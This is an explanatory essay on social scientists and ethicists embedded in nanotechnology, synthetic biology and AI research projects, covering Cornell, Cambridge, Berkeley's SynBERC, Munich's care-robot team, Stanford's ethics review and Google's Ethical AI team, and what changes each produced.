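A lone employee who achieves nothing in a badly designed job also tends to blame herself, whereas the members of a team of five may start to question the arrangement. Viseu called the emotional strain exceptionally high for this reason.

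"Designed" is too strong if it implies that somebody intended the failure. Congress left the details open, and Cornell's proposal described building the capacity to deal with issues as they arose. Viseu's evidence fits a less deliberate explanation, in which nobody gave the social scientist any authority and she then became an item to count in the reporting system.

### How reliable the account is

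Viseu worked from notes and documents, but she published her article eight years after leaving and chose the episodes herself. One date is doubtful, because she places the student readings in summer 2004 but seems to have moved to Cornell only that December. She also says that being a young woman without a permanent post made the imbalance of power worse, so an older man in the same job might have had an easier time.

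Neither the facility nor any defender of embedding appears to have published a direct reply. The director might have answered that he had hired Viseu to work on ethical issues, but she worked as an ethnographer and refused to name any. She was right that a fixed list of issues can become a set of boxes to tick, but she could have offered a provisional one. In July 2004, as concern grew about the toxicity of nanoparticles, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology's benefits, risks and uncertainties.

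Defenders could also blame her method, since she does not describe using anything like the decision protocol, and the eight STIR studies without it recorded no practical adjustments either. But the protocol needs someone who is making research decisions, and at Cornell those people were mostly the facility's users. Most STIR investigators also did not depend on their hosts for a salary.

The facility had few research agendas of its own, so Viseu's failure to change any is weak evidence that an in-house social scientist could not change research agendas elsewhere. The case is better evidence about how a host responds to comments on its own procedures.

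Her difficulties do not seem to have been unusual. The anthropologist Christopher Kelty told her he had started a database of names because so many embedded social scientists, mainly women, had emailed him with concerns. These people had a reason to write, so their number is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

The National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network reports that its ethics programme held discussions and focus groups with users of the Cornell facility in summer 2010, so the staff's reluctance to hear from users was not permanent. But the sessions produced a set of laboratory posters about responsible research, and users commented on the posters' messages rather than on how the facility ran its clean room.

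A successor network, NNCI, started in 2015, and some of its societal work was again close to publicity. At its North Carolina site, the societal team assessed all outreach and education, ran social media accounts and published a blog, according to the network. The team's coordinator was David Berube, who had complained of social scientists serving as "window dressing". The Texas programme ran until 2025 in a school of advertising and public relations, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Social & Ethical Implications of Nano*. The location suggests that the university thought the work resembled publicity, though a programme can do serious research in such a school. But the network gave the subject a more senior place than Cornell had. Wetmore writes in *Societal and Ethical Implications Activities in the NNCI* as an associate director responsible for it, and lists research and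 training alongside outreach.

### Viseu's remedies

Viseu wanted social scientists to work in teams with the power to define their own work, funding outside the host's control and evaluation by other social scientists. Her *Nature* article *Integration of social science into research is crucial* (2015) made a similar case to scientists, calling for teams with operational and financial autonomy.

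Each proposal corresponds to something that went wrong. A team could have supported her in the discussion of the videos, and a team that set its own agenda could have refused to build the database. Evaluators from her own field would probably have cared more about the quality of her ethnography than about the number of references on a website. The funding proposal stresses control because her post already depended on public money from the National Science Foundation, but that money reached her through the facility.

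Peer evaluation would need real authority. Lewenstein, a scholar in the in-house social scientist's field, supervised her directly until he left the project in 2006 and the law professor Doug Kysar replaced him. She could call Lewenstein after the director's complaint, but the portal remained the main item in the reports.

These remedies could reduce social scientists' access to the laboratory. A host that cannot direct a team's work has less reason to invite the team to its weekly meetings, where Viseu learned much of what she knew. She also wanted a separate granting body, loosely modelled on ELSI, which would put the critics even further from the laboratory.

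In an afterword written three years later, Viseu recommended "collaborative dissent" to people who have to work under existing arrangements. In this approach, partners acknowledge that they have different goals and do not treat disagreement as failure. She preferred it to the advice of Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, who wrote about their time in a synthetic biology centre that eventually dismissed Rabinow and recommended speaking the truth frankly. She also preferred it to the advice of Des Fitzgerald and colleagues, who recommended leaving some awkward things unsaid. But she had observed in her original article that disagreement is productive when the parties are equals, and an employee cannot create that equality by herself. Viseu claimed only that dissent might reduce the imbalance.

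### Doubleday at Cambridge

Robert Doubleday took a similar post at Cambridge University's nanoscience centre in 2004, under a more willing director, Mark Welland. Welland had helped write the Royal Society report and hired Doubleday to act on its recommendation of early public debate. Doubleday had also trained as a chemist. When Turney visited him for *Before you build that nanobot* (2005), Doubleday was six months into a job that would last at least two years. He was one sociologist in a centre with about 100 researchers.

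His duties included training doctoral students, translating public concerns into terms scientists could relate to, organising a broader public discussion and following developments in Europe. He also tried to keep an academic's distance from the enterprise. He worried that social science might become subservient to innovation, used to ease acceptance of "the next big thing after GM" (genetically modified food).

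Turney gives one example of a possible effect on research. Scientists were developing a sensor to collect data from parts of the body that existing sensors could not reach. Someone pointed out that the data might need to be kept private, and the scientists began to think about building encryption into the design. This is changed reflection, the second step of the scale, and would have become a change of procedure or design if they had added the encryption. Turney does not say who raised the point, so it may not have been Doubleday.

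Cambridge was also more open to outsiders than Cornell, where one employee taking notes had made the director uneasy. In 2005 Cambridge's nanoscience centre and Greenpeace UK jointly sponsored a citizens' jury in Halifax, which heard six witnesses from science, industry and campaigning groups over eight evenings, as Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* recounts. The centre also admitted ethnographers from a project with separate public funding. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, thank Doubleday and Welland for their support. Some of the scientists the project interviewed in Cambridge and Oxford later spent a day discussing nanotechnology with members of the public.

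Even with a supportive director, Doubleday ran into one of Viseu's main problems, the pressure to produce something visible. In their 2010 chapter, *Questioning interdisciplinarity*, Doubleday and Viseu reported that their duty to contribute "tangibly and immediately" to responsible development had damaged their attempts at laboratory ethnography. The chapter also gives Viseu's account some support, since Doubleday worked at a different university in a different country.

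Doubleday later led a three-year study of nano-biotechnology from Cambridge's geography department, funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The study included laboratory studies and new ways of working with scientists on the public issues their research raised, according to *Robert Doubleday* (Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard). He could still work with laboratories, but his funding no longer came through the centre he was studying, which was the change Viseu wanted.

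## Berkeley: ethics researchers in a synthetic biology centre

At Berkeley, social scientists had the formal rank that Viseu lacked at Cornell. Their host centre worked in synthetic biology, which redesigns living cells to make products such as drugs and fuels. The case is comparable to the nanotechnology ones because the same funder, the National Science Foundation, wanted the same integration of social and technical research.

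The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) set out to make biology as predictable as other kinds of engineering. UCSF's *Synthetic Biology* (2006) announced a five-year, $16 million grant from the foundation, with matching funds bringing the total to $20 million. Berkeley led the five universities involved, and the chemist Jay Keasling directed the centre. *Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2012) reports that the foundation made the award conditional on an "equal and integrated" component on social implications. The centre's plans to make biology easier to engineer and to share its materials and know-how openly had raised security concerns after the attacks of September 2001.

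Stephen Maurer, a lawyer, was the first person to hold the ethics post. He proposed monitoring "experiments of concern" and having synthetic biologists vote on rules for companies that make DNA to order. The companies would check orders against a database of sequences from known pathogens. Most of those involved thought the proposals were reasonable in substance, but they fell out over personalities and who should set the rules. In June 2006 Keasling and his colleagues took the proposals off a conference agenda at the last minute without telling Maurer, and nobody voted. This account comes from Rabinow and Bennett, who later had their own dispute with Keasling.

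### A division for "Human Practices"

Keasling next invited two professors to lead the work jointly. Paul Rabinow was a Berkeley anthropologist who had studied biotechnology for more than a decade, and Ken Oye was a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rabinow went to Washington that autumn to settle his terms with the foundation. He told Meyers (*On the Logic of Anthropological Inquiry*, 2013) that he had asked to collaborate while the engineering was under way, instead of studying its consequences from outside as ELSI had done. The foundation's officials and the centre's leaders agreed. The officials admitted they did not know what the component should look like and encouraged him to experiment.

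Rabinow recruited Gaymon Bennett, a theologian who had worked on the ethics of genomics and stem cells. They called the division Human Practices, and it was one of the centre's four research "thrusts", alongside Parts, Devices and Chassis. An early description, OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, assigns Oye intellectual property and applied research on security, environmental and health risks. It assigns Rabinow "fundamental" research on ethics and ontology, meaning the kinds of things synthetic biology brings into the world.

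In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists shared a field of problems, so collaboration required more than observation, advice or oversight. To improve security, some engineers hoped to design organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. Rabinow and Bennett replied that this dealt only with dangers that had a technical solution, and left the centre unprepared for unexpected events.

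The ethics researchers asked whether scientific work helped people to flourish, by which they meant well-being, courage, dignity, friendship and justice. Their subject therefore also included how scientists at the centre treated each other and shared power. Bennett (2011), in *Bio-fabrication*, recalls that both biologists and social scientists found this attention to everyday virtues and vices "trivial, irritating, and beside the point".

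Bennett had expected his colleagues to be irritated. He thought that showing people their own habits often exposes those habits as inadequate, and that people respond with indifference or try to silence the observer. He may be right, but this makes the approach hard to test, because colleagues may also be irritated by work that is no use to them.

The engineers and the funder had more conventional expectations. Bennett thought technologists wanted ethics to provide reassurance through communication, community building and public education. Companies involved in the centre wanted advice on what to tell the public in a disaster. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, wanted a practical handbook that scientists and industrial partners could understand.

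### How Rabinow lost the post

Jennifer Gollan reported the dispute in the *New York Times* in October 2011, in an article that GMWatch reprinted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). In March 2010 the National Science Foundation had criticised parts of the centre's research on security and risk as "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental". It said progress would require a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who was the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the work. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also resigned, including Anthony Stavrianakis, the critic of the STIR method.

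Rabinow told Gollan that he had proposed practical security measures in memorandums, publications and private conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He said he resigned because the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that paid them. Keasling replied that Rabinow had neither communicated what he wanted to do nor done it. Costa was more even-handed, saying that the scientists had waited for Rabinow to lead while he had waited for them to show more enthusiasm. The foundation's spokeswoman would not discuss its reasons.

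The centre's complaint has some support. Andrew Balmer and Kate Bulpin, two British social scientists who admired the project, warned in a review of the 2012 book that readers would need to know the authors' earlier writings and several difficult philosophical terms. A biologist looking for a safety procedure might well have given up on the book. Bennett also questioned whether material harm should take precedence over other concerns, and wrote that Human Practices had deliberately focused on other questions. That focus fits poorly with Gollan's description of Rabinow as a "biosafety expert" whose warnings went unheeded.

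But Rabinow had reason to feel that the terms had changed. The foundation whose officials encouraged open-ended exploration in 2006 found the results too observational in 2010. *Mismatched and misaligned* (Hey, 2024) reports that the foundation shifted its priorities around that time from cultural, political and economic questions to security and safety. The original division of labour had also given applied security research to Oye. A more practical anthropologist might not have done much better, since Maurer's proposals had been concrete and the centre's leaders had not let them come to a vote.

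Rabinow was a principal investigator, the position that Guston and Daemmrich later recommended for social scientists, but this did not solve the problem either. He had no power to make the other divisions adopt his proposals, and his position did not protect his leadership when the funder lost patience.

He objected internally and in public and ended up outside the centre, so he was not captured. It is less clear that he lost the post because he objected. In its published criticism, the foundation called the work too passive, a complaint that an official who wanted stronger security measures could also have made.

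### The centre's money

Gollan reported that Rabinow was paid about $723,000 over five years. Much of this was probably his group's budget rather than his salary, since he used the centre's money to fund doctoral students. The total equalled about 3% of the $23.3 million that the foundation had granted the centre by 2011.

Social research as a whole received more. Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019), in *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*, write that its share of the foundation's funding rose from about 10% to about 25% over the life of the centre. Even the lower figure is at least ten times the share that Guston estimated for societal research in the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The three, who had been investigators at the centre, recall that its social scientists still needed outside grants and relied heavily on an industrial advisory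 group, which took risk and governance seriously, to give their work credibility with colleagues.

The centre that Rabinow's group criticised also helped pay the group's students. According to Balmer and Bulpin, Rabinow and Bennett blamed the failure partly on how funds were distributed within the centre and how the National Science Foundation managed the grant. In January 2011 the foundation's social and economic sciences division began a separate grant of $292,233 to Berkeley for a follow-on project, Bios Technika. When Rabinow resigned that July, the work therefore had funding that Keasling did not control. This may have made it easier for him to leave, although he gave a different reason.

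### What happened to the security concerns

Rabinow's main worry was that somebody could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said the companies making the pieces could not tell what the finished product would be. Keasling thought it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would obtain and customise sequences this way, and said synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently. The centre added that its DNA and proteins were the same kind biologists had used since the 1970s and posed no new threat.

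By both sides' accounts, the centre did not carry out the proposals during Rabinow's tenure. Rabinow said it had ignored them, while Costa said it had wanted to act on them but had nobody to lead the work. Their agreement on this point is better evidence than either account alone. On the five-step scale, Rabinow's security work therefore shows no change in procedure, and nobody in the dispute mentions a project that the centre redirected or stopped.

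The centre's social research continued without him and moved closer to policy. Oye and his co-authors list studies of DNA-order screening, a problem both Maurer and Rabinow had raised, as well as human gene editing, the production of opiates by engineered organisms, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. They also mention practical work on the centre's own management and on iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. The work on management probably changed some procedures, but Oye and his co-authors give no example of a decision that came out differently.

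They call the centre "integrated but unequal", in contrast to the "separate but equal" nanotechnology-and-society centres in Arizona and Santa Barbara. The separate centres had secure budgets and chose their own questions, but were too far from the laboratories to influence them. That criticism is somewhat unfair to Arizona, which sent its STIR researchers into laboratories, but it fits the rest of that centre's work.

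Oye and his co-authors recommend keeping social scientists inside large technical projects, with more money and autonomy. They would also include social scientists and humanities scholars in the foundation's project inspection teams. These proposals resemble Viseu's remedies, but the researchers would remain part of the host project. The three authors expect arguments about whether social research is relevant to persist and perhaps get worse as a technology attracts more investment, and they advise funders to plan for this.

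### Bennett leaves the BIOFAB

From January 2010 to March 2011, Bennett tried again nearby as director of Human Practices at the BIOFAB, a new facility for manufacturing standard genetic parts. Its two directors were Adam Arkin, a Berkeley bioengineer, and Endy, who replaced Rabinow during this period.

The directors wanted Bennett's work to become routine and to have a "practical" relation to the facility's goals, but had no clear idea what it should be. One director said in public that Bennett's job was "keeping the bioengineers from slipping into nerd rapture". The other told Bennett privately that he wanted him there because "it was useful".

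Bennett studied the facility's first six months. He found that the biologists best able to standardise genetic parts were the least ready to commit to the idea that biology should work that way. The directors had good reason to care about this, since their facility existed to test the idea. But Bennett concluded that the inequality of power between biologists and everyone else was as strong in the facility's daily life as at the top. He decided that "loyalty to truth and seriousness" required him to leave.

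He conceded that the earlier work at SynBERC had disappointed everybody, including his own group, the biologists and the foundation. When the centre's research director regretted that the experiments at SynBERC and the BIOFAB had failed, Bennett disagreed vehemently. He considered them successful because they had identified the reasons for the breakdown. Rabinow was more modest and told Meyers that their experiment was "at best partially successful". Bennett's standard makes any carefully documented failure a success, which is reasonable for an anthropologist who wants to understand laboratories but hardly acceptable to a funder that had paid for better security.

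Bennett still saw a place for people who wish to "remain closely adjacent" to the life sciences without endorsing their promises of technical progress, prosperity and better health. They would study the research and choose their own questions. Since they could not reform the biologists, they would begin by working on their own habits and abilities.

A scholar who works alongside a laboratory, rather than as part of it, is harder to co-opt but also easier to ignore or keep out. Doubleday's later, externally funded project at Cambridge suggests that such scholars need not be isolated if the scientists are willing to work with them.

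### Social scientists' roles in Britain

British social scientists who joined synthetic biology projects also wanted to get beyond ELSI. In *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (2015), Balmer, Calvert and colleagues drew on their combined experience of working with scientists and engineers to describe the roles that social scientists had been given. Looking at roles helps explain what happened at Berkeley. The centre wanted a security adviser who could also prepare it to face the public, while Rabinow thought he had agreed to be an equal partner in research. Neither role was unreasonable, but nobody seems to have settled which one he had accepted.

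The British groups did not treat such differences as a reason to leave. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, a follow-up by Balmer and his co-authors, recommends experimenting, taking risks, reflecting together, discussing goals that the partners do not share, and being good neighbours. Discussing unshared goals early would have been especially useful at Berkeley. It would not have given Rabinow more power, but he might have learned before 2010 that the foundation wanted something else.

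The failure at Berkeley made this work more difficult. Some synthetic biologists dismissed Rabinow and Bennett's book as deliberately obscure or as an undignified airing of a private quarrel. Balmer and Bulpin report that scientists sometimes used Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about social scientists. Some of the British work later became financially independent. The Engineering Life project at the University of Edinburgh, for example, had its own grant from the European Research Council.

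### The complaints in 2022

In 2022, Maya Hey interviewed 11 laboratory researchers and five biosafety or biosecurity specialists in or near academic laboratories in the western and midwestern United States. Hey concluded that criticisms of ELSI from up to a decade earlier still seemed to apply. All five specialists, and two of the six senior scientists, thought that ELSI lacked enforcement power. Interviewees tended to see it as an outside compliance requirement added to a project, and some people at conferences spoke of "that ELSI stuff".

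Seven interviewees thought they could act on safety and security but found ELSI too diffuse. The foundation had expressed much the same preference in 2010. The preference is understandable, since a laboratory can screen an order or lock a freezer more easily than it can decide who should benefit from its work, but it leaves nobody responsible for the broader questions. One senior scientist complained that the field's leaders talked about jobs and money and avoided saying where the technology was going.

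Some of the scientists also saw delay as a danger. One early-career researcher pointed to the pandemic and asked what harm had come from being "very careful about development" when a vaccine might have come sooner. That argument is sometimes correct, and an embedded researcher who recommends caution has to answer it.

Hey's sample is small and consists of people who actively discussed responsibility, so it cannot establish how common these views are. The interviews also concern ELSI in general and do not test whether an embedded researcher would have helped. They do suggest an unmet need. The same early-career researcher wanted better ethics training and asked, "if I have an ethical question, who do I go to?"

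## Ethicists in university AI and robotics projects

Hey's interviewee wanted to know whom to ask about an ethical question. From 2020, two universities addressed this need among their AI researchers in different ways. The Technical University of Munich placed a team of ethicists, social scientists and lawyers in a robotics project, where they could advise researchers but not require changes. Stanford University required some of its researchers to complete an ethical review before receiving a grant.

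### The Munich approach

Munich's method began in 2020 as "embedded ethics" and was later renamed "embedded ethics and social science" because the social scientists' part had become as important as the ethicists'. Its creators want ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and engineers to work as partners throughout a technology's development. They look for problems that come up in the daily work rather than starting from a list of principles.

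The pilot project, Responsible Robotics, ran from 2020 to 2024. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) is the team's own account of it. The host was Munich's Geriatronics Initiative, where 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers worked under six senior scientists on robots for the care of older people. Their main project was GARMI, a humanoid robot for telemedicine, rehabilitation and emergency assistance.

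The embedded team had one or two researchers from each of four academic groups: science and technology policy, medical ethics and robotics in Munich, and law in Vienna. A Bavarian research institute paid for the work and divided the money equally among the groups, so the ethicists depended on neither the host nor each other. The ethicists therefore had colleagues and outside funding, two of the things Viseu had lacked at Cornell.

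The grant also paid two of the host's robotics researchers to be full members of the embedded team. They explained the engineering to the ethicists and put them in touch with the rest of the laboratory. The Arizona centre had similarly paid for part of its science students' time.

The team had no formal power over the robot. Its members attended the initiative's planning meetings, presented their findings and commented on the engineers' work, but Breuer and colleagues mention no right to block or delay a design. The team relied on interviews, laboratory visits, workshops and focus groups, in which small groups of care workers or members of the public discussed situations involving the robot. Breuer and colleagues do not describe using the STIR decision protocol.

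### From reassurance to a data recorder

The engineers were already meeting care workers and nursing students when the team arrived. At these sessions, the engineers showed videos about the research, told participants there was nothing to fear and let them operate a robot arm. They also asked for feedback, but the sessions were mostly designed to make people accept the robot.

The social scientists objected that nurses who are being reassured have little chance to explain what nursing involves. They published this criticism in 2023 and kept working with the initiative, which is evidence that it had not captured them. Their separate funding probably helped them stay independent.

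They also organised a workshop where three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built Lego models of a future for care robots. Breuer and colleagues claim only that such events "planted seeds" of greater openness among the engineers. Such openness counts as changed reflection, the second step of the five-step scale.

The clearest change to the robot came from a longer joint study. The ethicists had been working on the philosophical concept of responsibility, but the lawyers raised a more immediate problem. If GARMI injured somebody, investigators would have to reconstruct what had happened. The engineers proposed a data recorder. After the focus groups, the team also required that nurses, older users and others without technical training be able to understand the recording. The group then decided to build a recorder that stores as little data as possible and displays the robot's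 behaviour visually.

This is a change of procedure or design, the third step, because the robot's purpose stayed the same. It is better documented than most changes in the STIR studies. Jon Skerlj, a robotics researcher on the team, was first author of a 2023 publication on the recorder, so outsiders can check what the group designed. Engineers might have wanted a recorder anyway to diagnose faults, but they had less reason of their own to make it readable for a nurse, so the embedded team's influence is most believable there.

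Having some of the engineers on the embedded team's payroll also helped. Breuer and colleagues report the strongest effects among the technical researchers who belonged to the team, and say much less about how the other engineers changed. They call their evidence for the benefits of this training tentative.

### Where the work stalled

The team joined two years after the initiative started and missed its formative stages. The engineers were still building their first prototype, so there was time to influence the design, but they had already chosen to develop a humanoid robot for older people. Breuer and colleagues do not describe any attempt to reopen that choice.

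The focus groups with the public also produced less than the team had hoped. The researchers had written scenarios based on the initiative's current work, but participants kept bringing up superintelligence or robots that would replace human nurses entirely. The robotics researchers, who wanted advice on design, saw this as more of a setback than the social scientists did.

The team considered these subjects outside the scope of a study on assistance robots. Superintelligence does seem remote from the design of a robot arm, but people who may one day need care have good reason to ask whether a robot will replace their nurse, and this may matter more to them than any feature of GARMI. Stavrianakis had complained that STIR investigators only reflected back what was already present in the laboratory. Here the public raised new subjects, but the study did not take them up.

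The team's doctoral students found it harder to keep up the joint work as they advanced, because their degrees depended on research in their own disciplines. Some of the shared activities also had little to do with the robot. At a trade fair in 2022, the team shared the only stand devoted to social and ethical questions, and knowingly accepted the role of representing "ethics". Breuer and colleagues say that these early activities built trust but did not significantly change anyone's usual research.

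### STIR and AI teams

Researchers have also begun to use STIR in AI, but they have published little about its effects there. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), a paper on 70 ethics workshops, still cites studies such as Schuurbiers (2011) as evidence that STIR changes what practitioners consider and do. Nobody appears to have published results for a set of AI or data-science teams that could be compared with Fisher's figures for the 30 laboratories.

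The largest effort is in NeuroSys, a German research cluster that has received federal funding since 2022. Its members develop computer chips modelled on the brain, which could run AI with much less energy. Mareike Smolka, who earlier studied moments of unease in STIR collaborations, belongs to a group of social scientists inside the cluster. The group combines STIR with methods for examining visions of the future and for monitoring a project while it runs.

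The group interviewed 30 people with a stake in the technology and discussed the resulting scenarios at a workshop in 2023. In 2024 it brought the cluster's partners together to plan how to reach the scenarios they preferred. In 2025 it turned the plans into activities at further workshops and began showing pictures of the scenarios to students, young parents, churchgoers, retirees and others. It intends to pass their opinions to the cluster.

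This approach is closer to the Arizona centre's work than to Fisher's weekly conversations with a graduate student. It may reach the companies and funders who make decisions elsewhere, but its effect on any one decision is harder to trace. Neudert, Böschen and Smolka (2024), in *Integrating ethics and society in innovation ecosystems*, acknowledged that there was little empirical research on whether such an approach is practical. Smolka, Neudert and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Alignment Work*, likewise wrote that scholars lack knowledge of how research comes into line with society's concerns in practice.

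Another of Smolka's projects is closer to the original method. Smolka is working with two AI teams at OnePlanet, a research centre connected to Wageningen University in the Netherlands. One team develops robots that prune fruit trees, and the other predicts whether people are drinking enough. The project aims to improve how developers imagine their systems in society and to have a lasting effect on the centre's research. Smolka describes the project's design but does not yet report that it has changed any decisions.

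### Stanford's review before the money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review addresses a gap left by institutional review boards, which American universities use to protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that trains a model on existing data may also have no participants, so the board may decline to review the project.

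The review works through a funder, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Applicants attach a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also name the design decisions that will reduce those risks. The organisers added the second requirement because early applicants tended to mention a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

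HAI first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel those it wants to fund. At least two professors read each one, usually one from a related field and one from a different field. They comment on it and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends that HAI refuse the grant. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

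In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 back, all six for large grants and ten of the 35 for small ones. Three of the small projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

The newest totals come from Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the National Science Foundation dated 15 November 2024. By then the review had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter does not report how many proposals the panel sent back or whether HAI refused any, so the first-year figures are still the best guide to how strict the review is.

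The panel seems fairly lenient. One team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific design features that would prevent this. The researchers replied mainly about protecting their own data, then promised to explain the system's privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted that. Explaining the features in papers may influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the technology.

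Other applicants gave firmer commitments. A group developing AI tutors said it wanted to help teachers, not replace them, and the panel asked what in the design would ensure this. The group agreed to design its systems for use with a teacher in the room. The panel also pointed out that a tutor trained to keep students enrolled might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers said their project aimed in part to prevent this, and promised to consult experts on educational equality throughout.

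In a later case, applicants planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While reading the examples in the form's instructions, they realised that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The applicants consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The reviewers then began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

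### What the Stanford researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and received 26 replies, from 23 projects. Fifteen respondents (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their research. The figure is imprecise because there were so few replies, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%.

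Four of the six respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back (67%) reported an influence, as did 11 of the other 20. The Stanford Daily presented the 67% as a share of all 16 returned proposals, but the survey left out the large grants. The numbers are too small to show that being sent back made a difference, but they suggest that writing the statement and reading the comments can affect people even when the panel demands nothing more.

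The follow-up interviews are more informative, because the interviewers asked what had changed. Of 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. Six expected an influence later, since their projects had barely begun, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

One of the four had changed the way the team worked with local experts, and another how the project handled privacy and possible misuse. In the most striking case, Bernstein and colleagues say that a researcher studying buildings and well-being changed the project's guiding question, which would be the fourth step of the scale. The researcher was more cautious, saying "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy." This was a serious intention, but the team had not yet carried it out.

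### Advice during the work or a condition at the start

Stanford's procedure has the great advantage of reaching researchers who would never have invited an ethicist, whereas STIR and the Munich team needed a willing host. Nearly all the Stanford interviewees were new to structured ethics review outside the usual boards. When asked what ethical issues they normally dealt with, only three mentioned any beyond those boards' concerns. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

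Panel review also takes much less work. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad ways to use their technology, partly because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. In Munich, working with a single initiative took several researchers more than four years.

But a panel that reads proposals sees only what the researchers plan to do. A promise to consult nurses about a care robot would probably have satisfied it. Members of the Munich team sat in on the consultations and discovered that they were mostly reassurance. The data recorder also depended on the lawyers and engineers having known each other for years. Reviewers at the start could have asked who would be accountable for an accident, but they would have been less likely to produce a working answer.

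Bernstein and colleagues planned to check on the projects through researchers' annual reports to the funder. Neither their evaluation nor HAI's letter includes results from such checks. Without follow-up checks, the penalty applies only until the money arrives, and a researcher who later drops an inconvenient promise may lose nothing. The best arrangement would probably combine a review before funding with somebody who stays in contact with the project and can ask the funder to step in.

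The review also has power only over people who want HAI's money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar condition to other resources, such as permission to hire. A manager who needs staff would then have as much reason to answer an ethicist's questions as a professor who needs a grant. It would still matter who could overrule the ethicist, a power HAI kept for itself.

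### How far to trust the reports

Both sets of results rely heavily on people describing their own work. At Stanford, interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme asked the researchers under review about the review's influence. This is better than having the reviewers judge their own success. But the respondents might apply to HAI again, and some had chosen the programme because it included an ethics review. Nearly three-quarters thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which gave them another reason to think well of it. Nobody had measured their attitudes before the review.

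The 58% is therefore best read as the share who found the review useful in some way. The four concrete examples from 16 interviews give a better estimate of how often the review changed research, although the interviews were too early to include later changes.

The people who carried out the embedding in Munich also wrote the assessment of it. Three of the 11 authors were robotics researchers, so the account has more support from the host's side than Viseu's or Rabinow's. But the robotics researchers also had an interest in the project's success, and the team had no similar laboratory without ethicists for comparison. The recorder is good evidence that something changed, but the evidence for why it changed is mainly the authors' own account.

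Stanford's claims would be easier to test, because its applicants put their plans and promises in writing before the work began and the panel's comments are also on record. Someone unconnected with the review could compare the earliest of the 160 proposals with what the researchers built and published, and count how many promises they kept.

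## Google and Microsoft: in-house AI ethics teams

Stanford's reviewers could hold up a grant until a researcher answered them, but the ethics staff at Google and Microsoft usually had to persuade product teams that were free to ignore them. The company they scrutinized also paid their salaries, as Cornell had paid Viseu's. Unlike Viseu, they worked in teams, and many of them were engineers.

### Google's Ethical AI team

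Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images, joined Google in 2016 to work on bias in machine learning. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that her first paper there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers. Colleagues often praised her ideas and then did nothing. In late 2017 she formed a small team to research ethical AI, and in September 2018 Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader.

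Gebru came from Microsoft's research division. While Gebru worked there, she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis services, including Microsoft's own, identified the gender of white men almost perfectly but made many mistakes with Black women. Microsoft's laboratory put a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. A large company could tolerate an employee publicly criticizing one of its products, at least in 2018.

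Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists, and the Google team grew to about a dozen people. Its main job was research, while Google's other groups working on what it called responsible AI had closer ties to the business. Mitchell also wanted to change products, but product teams rarely had engineers to spare for this, so she sometimes wrote the code herself.

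According to Simonite, the team noticed that Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to assume that an engineer was a man. One member had a quiet talk with an engineer on the product, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also invented Model Cards, short documents that describe how well an algorithm works and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud computing division adopted them for the public descriptions of some of its systems. Both results are changes of procedure or design, the third step of the five-step scale.

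The other result went further. Amazon and Microsoft were selling face recognition for almost any purpose, including police work. With the team's help, Google limited its service to recognising public figures and offered it only to media companies it had vetted. Withholding a broader product meant giving up possible revenue, and it belongs on the fifth step. None of the nanotechnology or synthetic biology studies reported anything comparable.

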